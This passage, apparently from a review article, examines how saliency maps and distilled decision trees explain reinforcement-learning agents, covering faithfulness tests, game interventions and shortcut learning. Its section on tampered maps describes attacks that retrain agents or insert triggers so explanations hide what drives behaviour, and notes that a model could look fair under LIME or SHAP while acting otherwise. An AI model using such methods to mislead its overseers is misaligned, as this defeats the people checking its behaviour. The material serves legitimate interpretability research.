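As the table shows, the results nearly reversed. Occlusion's Q-value score rose from 0.54 to 2.98 in the noise test and fell from 3.08 to 0.32 in the black test, making it worse than random maps there. SARFA's advantage score rose from −0.74 to 1.12 with noise and fell from 1.70 to 0.23 with black. On Frostbite, SARFA with blur scored 0.73 on the advantage in the noise test, well above the 0.40 for random maps. On Space Invaders, grey occlusion and SARFA with blur moved slightly ahead of random maps, scoring 1.04 and 1.02. Breakout did not follow the pattern, as LIME did best there on most measures and the scores varied most between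 states.

A perturbation map therefore shows how sensitive the network is to one particular kind of masking. Researchers introduced blurring partly to avoid choosing a colour, but the blurred maps also did well in one test and poorly in the other. RISE came closest to working in all four versions, though it usually scored far below a method whose masking matched the test.

The match also makes the highest scores less impressive, because occlusion with black ranks pixels by what happens when black covers them, and the black test measures something very similar. Huber and colleagues left out the reverse of the insertion test, which hides the most salient pixels first, because it was too close to how perturbation methods make their maps. Their results suggest that the insertion test has a milder form of the same problem.

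If the normalised output rises steadily from 0 to 1, its average can't exceed 1, but occlusion's Q-value scores were 3.08 on Ms. Pac-Man and 5.65 on Frostbite. The network must therefore have predicted a higher return for some partly hidden frames than for the full frame. A map can thus get a high score by uncovering pixels in an order that pushes the prediction above the network's original estimate instead of restoring it. Huber and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes assigned a higher value to a completely hidden frame than to the original.

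### Testing the tests

The insertion test shares a weakness with the perturbation methods, because its partly hidden frames never occur in the game. If the output stays low when the ball appears, the test can't be used to tell whether the map was wrong about the ball or the network is responding erratically to an unfamiliar frame.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, measured how consistent such tests are. They used one network that classifies small photographs, four saliency methods and an edge detector. In one test, they replaced pixels, starting with the most salient, and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. Gradient times input scored best when they replaced pixels with the average colour, but SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, scored best when they used random colours.

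Removing the *least* salient pixels first reversed the ranking, and the edge detector was among the best methods. It gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these with the average colour removes little information. A method can therefore do well on this test of faithfulness to the network without using the network.

Rankings also differed from image to image. On a scale where 1 means every image gives the same ranking and 0 means the rankings agree no better than chance, the highest value was 0.48. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues point out that they studied a single network and that the tests could be more consistent on others. They recommend using several tests and investigating why they disagree, as Huber and colleagues did.

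*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, notes that perturbation test results still depend on the size of the masked regions, what replaces them and which class's score the researcher measures. It also cites work on replacements that look more like the training data. Another option, called ROAR, is to remove the salient pixels from all the training images and train a new network on the altered images, so that masked images are no longer unfamiliar to it. This takes a lot of computation and tests a saliency method as a whole, not an individual map. For an agent, it would also mean comparing two policies that may play differently.

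Researchers still use measures of faithfulness to compare new methods. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) trains a separate network, VisionMask, to produce saliency maps for a given agent, and reports that its maps are more faithful than those of five other methods across six environments. Given the reversals in Huber and colleagues' study, a ranking like this is convincing only if it holds when the masking changes.

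### Tests in a running game

The insertion test examines one frame at a time and doesn't measure effects on the game. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common alternative, in which researchers remove the features or moments that an explanation identifies as critical and measure how much the agent's performance drops. They can also remove the supposedly unimportant ones, which should make little difference.

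*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) applies this idea to robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. It hides the highest-ranked blocks of input, restarts the robot from the same position and records whether it still completes the task. A second test hides everything except those blocks. Rankings based on complete runs did better in both tests than rankings based on how much the robot's immediate action changed. This is a reason for caution about Atari saliency maps, nearly all of which measure the immediate output. Success was low for every method when the robot had only the top-ranked blocks, so the second test can compare rankings but doesn't show that any of them found everything the robot needs.

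Beylier and colleagues checked their object-level maps against behaviour in Breakout. By the end of training, DQN agents and the related QR-DQN agents had about 60% of their relevance on the bricks, while A2C and PPO agents had about 20%. When the bricks were recoloured, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost up to nearly all of their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents lost almost none. A control that recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, affecting a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any agent's reward. The difference in relevance also appeared with three other saliency methods.

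This is better evidence than an insertion score, because the maps correctly indicated which agents would fail after a visible change to the game. But the relevance percentages are hard to interpret. For A2C and PPO agents, the maps assigned a fifth of the relevance to the bricks, yet these agents played almost as well when the bricks changed colour. They may have used the bricks' positions, which stayed the same, or the 20% may have had little to do with how they played. The comparison is also between only two groups of algorithms, which differ in other ways, such as whether they learn from stored experience.

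None of these tests compares a map with a known answer. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) provides a system where the answer is known, a version of the Atari console that researchers understand completely and can compute gradients through. A method that explains the console incorrectly would be hard to trust on a network, though a method that explains it correctly might still fail on a trained agent.

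### Maps that someone has tampered with

The errors described so far were accidental, but Huai, Sun and colleagues (2020) deliberately altered the saliency maps of Atari agents in two ways in *Malicious Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Interpretations*.

The first attack by Huai and colleagues adds a fixed pattern to one corner of the image the agent sees. It does this only in the 10% of time steps where the choice of action matters least, so that the total reward stays close to normal. In an example from Pong, the pattern made the agent move up instead of down, but the gradient-based map did not highlight the corner, so it missed a known cause of the agent's action.

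In the second attack, Huai and colleagues changed the agent by retraining a DQN to keep playing well while lowering the scores of the pixels that its gradient map had ranked highest. The retrained agent earned about as much reward as the original, but in Pong only about 10% of the original map's top 706 pixels were still in the top 706. Two random selections of that size would also overlap by about 10%, because 706 pixels are a tenth of the frame.

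This is possible because gradients depend partly on how the network would respond to images that never occur in the game, as in the earlier example with two pixels that always have the same brightness. An attacker can change those responses without changing how the agent plays. Huai and colleagues compared maps and rewards, so we don't know whether the retrained agent still relied on the same objects. Either way, someone who downloads a trained agent can't treat a reassuring gradient map as proof of what the agent uses.

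*ARB4WM* (2026) reports that small, deliberately misleading changes to the input also shift the occlusion maps of four agents from the Dreamer family, which learn to predict their environment. But if the attack has changed how the policy responds when parts of the input are hidden, the changed map may accurately reflect the disrupted policy.

Perturbation methods can also be fooled. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises earlier work in which researchers built a model that discriminated against people in real cases but looked fair under LIME and SHAP, because it behaved differently on the artificial inputs that both methods use. An Atari agent could in principle do the same, since no ordinary frame contains a moving grey square or a patch of blur. A network trained to recognise altered frames could produce a saliency map centred on the ball but play the real game by some other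 rule.

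## Does a bright region show why the agent acted?

If a gap in the Breakout wall is bright on a saliency map that is faithful to the network, this supports the claim that the gap affects the network's output in that frame. Researchers usually want a stronger claim, for example that the agent has learned what a tunnel is and aims the ball at it. A single map can't establish that claim, because it covers other frames and future actions.

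### 46 claims, three experiments

Atrey and colleagues checked how often researchers test the stronger kind of claim. Among 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods for agents, they found 11 that used maps as evidence about behaviour. These papers made 46 claims. All of them treated bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained what the agent was doing. Only three of the claims came with any further experiment.

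Two of the three experiments changed the game image. In Ms. Pac-Man, researchers added a pellet beside a route the agent had followed in training, and the agent did not eat it. In Space Invaders, they turned the aliens' triangular formation upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the formation. In the third experiment, researchers suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen was low. They watched several more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

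Some of the other claims would be hard to test, because it is unclear what observation would count against them. One is that a driving agent "celebrates in advance" when it is close to its goal, and another is that a Seaquest agent mistook a diver for an enemy.

The survey is small and covers papers up to 2019, and 17 of the 46 claims come from a single paper. It shows that untested claims were common, but 3 in 46 is not a reliable estimate for the whole field.

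### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey and colleagues propose a template for claims that an experiment could prove wrong:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For Breakout, the explanation becomes "bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, resulting in it moving the paddle to hit the ball towards that tunnel". A researcher can then check separately whether the bricks are bright in the saliency map, whether the network responds to tunnels in general, and where the ball goes.

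Checking the last two requires situations in which the concept stays the same while other things change. Blurring a patch can't provide them, because it alters the picture and leaves the game as it was. The template therefore comes with a classification of interventions:

| Intervention | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Pixels only | Adding noise or blurring a patch |
| Semantics-preserving | Pixels and game state, but not the concept of interest | Reflecting the wall, tunnel included |
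| "Fat-hand" | Pixels, game state and the concept of interest | Teleporting the player to a new position |

"Fat-hand" is a term from causal modelling for a clumsy intervention that alters more than the researcher intended.

The second and third types are game-state interventions, which require a game that researchers can edit. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) built *Toybox*, an editable reimplementation of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. A researcher can pause a game, change its state, for example by moving an enemy, and resume. The program then redraws the image, so the network receives a frame with no blur or grey square.

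### A tunnel on the other side

Atrey and colleagues used Toybox to test three claims on agents trained with A2C, an actor-critic method. They made gradient, blur and object-masking maps for each test.

The researchers first tested the claim that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. In the original Breakout frame, the tunnel was bright on the saliency map. When they reflected the wall from left to right, the brightness did not follow the tunnel, even when they also reflected the ball and paddle. Sliding the bricks to the left made the tunnel less bright, and sliding them to the right made it brighter. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location and that the agent had not learned to aim at tunnels in general.

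This reasoning assumes that a learned concept produces similar saliency wherever the concept appears, but training doesn't require that. The convolutional layers apply the same filters across the whole image, but the layers after them have separate weights for each location. An agent that nearly always digs its tunnel on one side needs a rule only for that side.

Suppose that the original tunnel is on the left. At least three rules could then be at work, and they predict different results when the wall is reflected:

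| The agent's rule | Saliency on the reflected tunnel | Where the agent aims |
|---|---|---|
| Aim at any tunnel | Bright | Right |
| Aim at a tunnel if it is on the left | Dim | No longer left, and not specifically right |
| Aim left, whatever the bricks look like | Dim | Still left |

The published test rules out the first rule, if we accept the assumption about saliency. It can't distinguish between the other two, because it measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball. If the second rule is right, the original map was accurate and the tunnel did influence the agent in that frame. The only mistake was to generalise from one tunnel to all tunnels. If the third rule is right, the tunnel had nothing to do with the agent's aim.

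Tosch and colleagues measured behaviour in an agent trained by a different method, PPO. For each brick, they removed the rest of its column, leaving a tunnel one brick short of complete, and recorded how long the agent took to hit that brick. The agent cleared one central column very quickly and was somewhat slower on the column to its left and on some bricks in the upper left. All the other bricks took about equally long. The agent hit the ball to predictable places whatever the layout of the wall, which fits the third rule best. An agent can therefore look as if it is tunnelling without responding much to tunnels, though this result doesn't settle what the A2C agent had learned.

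### The score display in Amidar

Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The printed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's own figure. Since the game is deterministic, one possible explanation is that the agent had memorised a route and used the score to keep track of its place. Atrey and colleagues tested this by changing the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
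- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

All four changes affected the reward, usually because the agent died early, and some lowered it more than others. But the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern. For the object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so differences in saliency accounted for at most 7.5% of the variation in reward.

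These correlations are weak, whether or not they are statistically significant. The paper's main text reports all but one as insignificant, but the appendix shows all but the fixed score as significant. Neither version means much, because the calculation treats successive moments of a game as independent.

The paper correctly concludes that saliency doesn't determine behaviour, but this is less damaging to the maps than it sounds. If one logit includes the term 2 × score, that term's derivative with respect to the score is 2 whether the display is correct, frozen or nonsense, although the agent may act differently in each case. We would therefore expect steady saliency from an agent that reads the score, even as its reward changes. The maps correctly showed that the display affects the output, as the lost reward confirms, but they don't show what the agent uses the score for.

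### Enemies near and far

In the same game, enemies seemed to become brighter as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues checked this pattern over 1,000 frames and found no consistent relationship between an enemy's saliency in the object-masking maps and its distance from the player. Only two enemies showed a statistically significant correlation, and one was brighter when near while the other was brighter when far. When the researchers then moved enemies closer or further away, the correlations were all between −0.063 and 0.039.

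The paper also reports no correlation for the blur maps, but its appendix gives correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32 for all five enemies in ordinary play, so nearer enemies did tend to be slightly brighter. Distance would account for 4% to 10% of the variation in brightness. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, only one of the five still showed a significant effect, and it was small. The viewers had probably noticed a real but weak pattern and concluded too much from it.

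Distance is also a flawed measure of danger. Tosch and colleagues found that Amidar's enemies move in fixed loops, apparently read from a table, so an enemy that a researcher puts next to the player jumps to its next scheduled position. An agent that had memorised the loops could predict the enemies' positions and would have little need to react to how close one looked. When they made enemies start near the player, the agent survived surprisingly well by using its jump button. Without jumps it died quickly, unless the enemies kept to their usual loops. Saliency that ignores distance may therefore accurately reflect that the agent has memorised the loops.

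All three tests produced evidence against the proposed explanation, but they cover two games and one training method, and the researchers picked the claims after watching for unusual or popular behaviour. We can't estimate from these tests how often such explanations are wrong. Atrey and colleagues say that they chose the agent arbitrarily and that their contribution is the testing method.

### Does the Pong agent exploit determinism?

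One of the untested claims in the survey is about Pong. The agent trained by Greydanus and colleagues won more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top, but they changed their minds when they saw the saliency maps. As the ball approached, the agent's paddle was bright and the ball was dark. After the kill shot, the ball was bright and both paddles were dark. They inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that works because the game is deterministic, and that it had overfitted to this opponent.

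The ball may be dark for at least two other reasons. The agent may be using its memory of earlier frames, which the blur leaves intact, or it may be using the opponent's paddle, which carries almost the same information as the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports a correlation of 99.6% between the vertical positions of the ball and that paddle. If the network can use either object, blurring one at a time may leave both dark.

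The bright ball after the kill shot is also weak evidence. Greydanus and colleagues say the paddles are dark because neither can affect the outcome any more. But then the agent's next move can't affect it either, so any bright region on the actor's map at that moment explains a choice that doesn't matter.

A researcher could test the claim with a game-state intervention: pause the game just after the opponent hits the ball, shift the ball's path up or down by more than the height of a paddle, and resume. An agent that tracks the ball would adjust, while one running through memorised actions would move to where the ball would have gone and miss. Repeating the trial with the opponent's paddle frozen, with and without the shift, would show whether the agent was using that paddle as a stand-in for the ball. Each trial should use a fresh episode, because Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated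 interventions work poorly on agents with memory.

An easier test for memorisation is to make the game repeat the agent's previous action at random steps. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) train their agents with a 25% chance of this at each step. A memorised sequence of actions would soon stop matching the state of the game. But an agent that tracks the ball might also play worse with unreliable controls, so moving the ball is the more specific test.

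Experiments on other Pong agents suggest that Greydanus and colleagues may have been right about overfitting but wrong about how it works. Delfosse and colleagues made saliency maps for PPO and DQN agents in which the ball and both paddles were bright. When they hid the opponent's paddle but let it keep playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play, so the agents evidently depended on that paddle far more than the maps suggested. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) reports signs of the same dependence in a custom version of Pong, in agents trained against an opponent that always follows the ball.

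A frame without an opponent is unfamiliar to the network, which could explain some of the drop. A variation called LazyEnemy avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but motionless while the ball travels towards the agent.

### Maps first, experiments second

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring, not explaining. Researchers can use the maps to form hypotheses, then test them with interventions. Without the maps, few people would have thought to test whether an Amidar agent reads the score. Sometimes a simple count from recordings of ordinary play is enough to cast doubt on an explanation, as with the enemies in Amidar.

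Testing has also become easier since 2019. Blüml and colleagues offer more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games, made by overwriting values in the console's memory because the games' source code isn't public. *JAXtari* (2026) rewrites the games' logic so that researchers can edit the rules directly. Cases where the correct explanation is already known are still rare, though. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* points out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps in only one case, using a clue they had added to the image.

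Beylier and colleagues have done the most to make saliency maps part of an experiment. They turn the maps into numbers for each object, compare agents under controlled conditions, test behaviour, track the numbers throughout training, and repeat the analysis with other saliency methods. One example is the Breakout test in which recoloured bricks ruined the performance of some agents but not others.

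Tracking relevance during training can reveal changes that a map of the finished agent can't. In Breakout, agents trained with all four algorithms soon shifted relevance from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle, before their scores noticeably improved. The DQN agents then shifted back to the bricks early, just as their scores levelled off at around 200, while the other agents reached about 400. The timing suggests a causal link between the shifts in relevance and the scores, but doesn't establish it.

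Beylier and colleagues used a custom Pong with a second ball. In one version, the second ball was worth nothing, and in the other, the agent earned a reward each time its paddle hit that ball. After training, most of the relevance was on the original ball in the first version and on the second ball in the other. They then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which the agent could reach only one ball. The agents mostly went for the ball with the higher relevance, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference.

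Much of this agreement is unsurprising, because the rewards shaped both the maps and the behaviour. The agreement is more telling for agents from the first version, whose maps still showed some relevance on the worthless ball and who still sometimes played it, which no one would have predicted from the rewards alone.

Another experiment used a simulated arm that presses coloured buttons. Input from the agent's joints and muscles had more relevance than its visual input, which suggested that it had memorised where the buttons were. In agents trained with buttons that moved, the buttons had more relevance. But these agents scored only −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for the original agents, so the experiment compared agents that had learned the task with agents that mostly hadn't. Moving the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones would have directly tested whether it had memorised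 their positions.

The method also needs someone to define the objects in advance, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that relations such as distance and speed are hard to label. The method can show that the ball matters more than the score, but not whether the agent responds to the ball's height or to its distance from the paddle. In terms of the template, it provides good evidence about X and B but much less about R.

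### An air-traffic agent and a zone that never moves

Applied work doesn't always include such tests. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a DQN to steer a simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. The network receives six numbers: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. At each step, the aircraft turns five degrees left or right, or keeps its heading. The saliency "map" is a bar chart of how strongly the highest action value responds to each input.

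Mehmeti and colleagues describe three phases in one sample flight. They say the agent first balances safety against progress. Between steps 150 and 200, the bars for the zone's coordinates peak, which they interpret as heightened awareness of the zone. After that, the target dominates, which they interpret as confidence in the route. They report no intervention that tests these interpretations. A map of the highest action value also doesn't show why the agent turned left rather than right.

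A more basic problem is that the zone's centre is always at (20, 20), so the network can't learn what changes in that input mean. Suppose a hidden unit multiplies the zone's first coordinate by a weight w and adds a constant b. The result is 20 whether w = 1 and b = 0 or w = 0 and b = 20. Two networks that differ only in this way produce identical routes, but the derivative with respect to the coordinate is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. As the aircraft moves, different hidden units switch on and off, so the bars for the zone can rise and fall even if the agent has only learned which parts of the grid to avoid.

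Mehmeti and colleagues call their approach preliminary and plan to add counterfactual explanations. A simpler check would be to place the no-fly zone across the agent's usual route, give the network the new coordinates, and see whether the aircraft turns.

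## Can these explanations expose an agent that succeeds for the wrong reason?

An agent can earn a high return by relying on something that predicts reward during training but has no necessary connection to the task. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. The return doesn't reveal the shortcut, because the shortcut keeps working as long as the game stays the same. Being able to detect shortcuts would be a strong reason to use saliency maps or distilled policies.

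### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example from CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and buzzsaws, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training on 100,000 levels, the agent played levels with the coin somewhere else. It still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

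Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a goal other than the one that earned it reward. The reward was correct, so this differs from the problem of a badly chosen reward, where the agent scores well while doing something unwanted.

Their formal definition requires that the agent score badly in the new situation and that its path τ satisfy p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). Here p_agt is the path's probability averaged over policies that each pursue some goal, and p_dev is its probability averaged over arbitrary policies. They checked the definition on artificial paths through a 20 by 20 grid. Paths to the goal's old position were rated 99.99% likely to be goal-directed, compared with 7% for random paths.

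A success rate can hide the problem, because the coin often lies on the agent's route. In the follow-up study *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to seek them anywhere. But someone has to suspect that the agent relies on the coin's position before they will think to vary it, and an explanation would be useful if it raised that suspicion.

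Langosco and colleagues made gradient maps of the critic in their CoinRun agent, in which the end wall was at least as bright as the coin. From the maps alone, they concluded only that the wall seemed more important and that the coin might still matter somewhat. They learned more from a direct test, which compared the critic's average output on images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The coin made no discernible difference.

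The agent's actor had apparently learned to move right, not to reach the end wall. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right in all 114 trials, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. A saliency map may highlight nothing for such a rule. For example, if the logit for "right" is 5 whatever the image contains, every pixel's score is 0.

### A shortcut that researchers planted

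Greydanus and colleagues tested their blur method on a shortcut they had built. In three Atari games, they added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. For the agents they called overfit, these pixels marked the action a strong expert agent was most likely to take, while for the control agents they had random values. Both groups learned by imitating the expert rather than by trial and error.

Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level. The researchers couldn't tell the overfit agents from the others by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. The overfit agents' maps were bright on the hint pixels.

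Greydanus and colleagues then surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, answered questions, watched the same videos with saliency maps added, and answered again. One question was which agent had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Videos alone | Videos with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
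| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

Votes for the control agent rose from 11 to 18. The students also said what they thought each agent mainly used to make its decisions. For the overfit agent, 21 students named the ball without maps, and 21 named the hint pixels with maps. At least three students therefore noticed the shortcut but didn't conclude that the control agent was more robust.

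Every student saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched them twice. Some of the change may therefore come from seeing the videos a second time or being asked the same question again.

The shortcut was also very easy to find, because the researchers knew about it, it was visible on the screen, and it was in one place, away from the action. They could instead have hidden the hint in the ball, by making it slightly lighter when the expert would move left. Blurring the ball would then have removed both the hint and the ball's position. The ball could have been bright on both agents' maps, and the maps would not have shown which agent relied on the hint.

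### Pong agents that follow the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues found a shortcut in Pong that nobody had deliberately introduced. They were working with agents called SCoBots, which start from a list of the objects on the screen and calculate relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and VIPER distils that network into a decision tree.

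In one Pong state, the tree's choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. This led the researchers to notice that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, so an agent can judge the ball's height from that paddle. The paddle may even be a more reliable guide than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

Saliency maps had not revealed this. As the previous section described, the ball and both paddles were bright on the pixel agents' maps. Yet both the pixel agents and the SCoBots, which had averaged 16 to 17 points in the normal game, did no better than random play once the opponent was invisible. Random play averages −20.7, and the lowest possible score is −21.

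Blüml and colleagues provide stronger evidence with LazyEnemy, the variation that keeps the opponent visible but motionless as the ball approaches the agent. They tested six kinds of pixel agent:

| Agent | Normal Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

A motionless opponent should make Pong easier. To check this, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people. Each practised one of 15 Atari games, then played both the normal version and an altered one. People did better on the altered version in 13 of the games, including Pong. The collapse in five of the agents' scores is therefore hard to explain unless those agents relied on the opponent's movements. IMPALA's score hardly changed, so the shortcut isn't inevitable, although IMPALA was a weaker player in the normal game.

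The maps marked the opponent's paddle as one of three important objects, and the tree added a more specific hypothesis about which measurement involving that paddle affected the action. But the tree came from a network that received a list of objects, so it was not direct evidence about the pixel agents. It could also have been wrong about that network, because the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost interchangeable in ordinary play, and CART could choose the paddle even if the network used the ball. Only the altered games showed that the agents depended on the opponent.

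### Editing the copy

The INTERPRETER program for Pong, printed earlier, has the same weakness in one of its tests, `enemy.y <= 0.25`. Kohler and colleagues replaced `enemy.y` with `ball.y`, with no further training. The edited program played normal Pong as well as before, and its score no longer dropped in LazyEnemy.

Editing the distilled program does not change the teacher network. That is fine if the program replaces the network. If the network stays in control, the flaw remains, and distilling the network again may produce a new program with the old test in it.

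Delfosse and colleagues corrected their agents by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining. The new SCoBots averaged 17.5 points in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 for the old ones, and could also play against an invisible opponent. Retraining changed the network as well as the tree. The researchers could remove the opponent this way only because the network took a list of objects as input. With a pixel agent, they would have had to alter the images or the game.

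Another edit by Kohler and colleagues changed the agent's goal to one that people preferred, rather than correcting a shortcut. The manual for Seaquest tells players to rescue divers, but the game gives the agent no reward for doing so. The distilled program imitated a network that pursued the reward it was given, and it rescued at least one diver in only 18.6% of games. The researchers added a line at the top of the program that sends the submarine up whenever the first diver's horizontal position is greater than 0, and the figure rose to 98.5%.

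### What each method can miss

Kohler and colleagues point out that saliency maps show which inputs affect a decision but not how the policy uses them. In Pong, a map that highlights the opponent could come from a policy that aims the ball away from the opponent, as a good player does, or from one that uses the opponent to locate the ball. These two policies could produce very similar maps in normal play and then behave completely differently in LazyEnemy.

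A distilled tree shows how it uses each input, but only for the inputs it was given. If researchers had distilled the agents with the hint pixels into trees that received only the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks, none of the trees' tests could have included the hints. The trees would have had to predict the agents' actions from those positions, and they would have looked like sensible policies.

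Small trees can also leave out rare behaviour. Suppose a network drives a car well except that it accelerates at an unusual road sign, which appears in 10 of 10,000 recorded states. A student that never accelerates there still agrees with the network 99.9% of the time. If the other 9,990 records all have the same action, the Gini impurity is about 0.002, so a test for the sign can lower it by at most that much. A tree with a limited number of leaves will test for other things instead, and the reader will see a policy without the dangerous rule.

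Q-DAgger's weights would help only if the sign were important according to the network's own values. A network that wrongly treats the sign as harmless may give it a low weight. Choosing the student with the highest return makes the mistake even harder to expose, because a student that drives safely past the sign will score higher than one that copies the network's mistake.

A saliency map could reveal the sign's influence, but only if someone looked at the map for one of those ten states. Both methods therefore depend on finding the right situations to examine. The tree also needs the right features and enough leaves.

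### Looking for flaws nobody knew about

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, investigated a CoinRun agent without a particular flaw in mind. Instead of scoring pixels, they scored the activations in a hidden layer of the network, using a method called integrated gradients:

attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

Here a is the list of activations, F is the part of the network that turns them into a state value, and α runs from 0 to 1, scaling the activations from 0 to their actual values. The attributions add up to the network's value estimate minus the estimate it would give if all these activations were 0.

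The researchers grouped the layer's channels into a few features and labelled each by looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly. The resulting maps mark coins, buzzsaws and enemies in different colours and show whether each raises or lowers the value. They therefore show more about how the network uses an object than an ordinary saliency map does.

These maps helped uncover mistakes that nobody had planted. Hilton and colleagues searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the network had predicted. At one such moment, the network's estimated chance of completing the level jumped from 95% to 98% because it mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Both mistakes were too brief to affect play. The maps also helped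 explain some of the agent's failures, which occurred in about one level in 200. In one case, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it until it was too late for the agent to avoid it.

To test their labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network, removing the feature they had labelled "buzzsaw" from the input to the next layer. The agent then failed because of buzzsaws in 12.76% of levels instead of 0.37%, while its other failures barely changed. This is good evidence that the label was correct. But when they left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, the failure rate was 32.20%. The edited network could evidently still detect many buzzsaws in some other way that the maps had not identified.

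The maps also did not reveal a much larger flaw to the researchers. In their training levels, as in those of Langosco and colleagues, the coin was always at the end. Their published network also runs past a coin placed elsewhere, at least in the slightly different version of CoinRun where this was discovered. The maps had correctly shown that coins raised the value estimate in ordinary levels, so it would have been natural to infer that the agent was trying to reach them.

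Hilton and colleagues noticed that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. They pointed out that a network could raise its estimate by 1% for each, or raise it by 3% for the coin and lower it by 1% for the wall, with much the same result. They offered this to explain why some attributions had unexpected signs. They could also have used it as a reason to test the agent with the coin moved, but they did not.

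Their experiments on the variety of training levels suggest another way to look for flaws. They trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged how many of each network's features made sense. The share was 20% for 100 levels and 84% for 100,000, averaged over both researchers and two networks of each kind. The networks trained on 100 levels completed only about 63% of new levels, compared with over 99% for those trained on 100,000. Features that make no sense may therefore be a sign that an agent has memorised its training levels. However, the judgements were subjective, and the researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network was trained on. Features that make sense also don't guarantee that an agent succeeds for the right reason, since the network that ignored moved coins had many such features.

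Greydanus and colleagues used saliency maps to investigate agents that were already playing badly. Several of their partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to track the corridors and ignore the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that the agents received no penalty when a ghost caught them. The maps helped with diagnosis, but the low scores had already shown that something was wrong.

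Changing the game can expose an agent's hidden flaws even without an explanation of its policy. When Blüml and colleagues stopped all the cars in Freeway, a game where a chicken has to cross a busy road, a DQN agent's score fell from 27 to 0 and a PPO agent's fell from 31 to about 8. These results show a serious problem but not its cause, which a saliency map or a distilled decision tree could help narrow down.

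None of these studies was a blind test of either method. In such a test, one team would train some agents with hidden shortcuts and some without. Other teams would receive saliency maps, a distilled tree or only videos of play, and would try to identify the flawed agents and their flaws. The agents without shortcuts would be needed to count false alarms, because a team that called every agent flawed would never miss a flawed one.

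## How well do people understand agents with these explanations?

A blind test for hidden shortcuts would be hard. Most studies that involve people set them easier tasks, and measure one or more of the following:

- whether people can predict the agent's next action
- whether they can describe its strategy
- whether they can tell which of two agents is better, as in the hint-pixel survey
- how much they say they trust the agent

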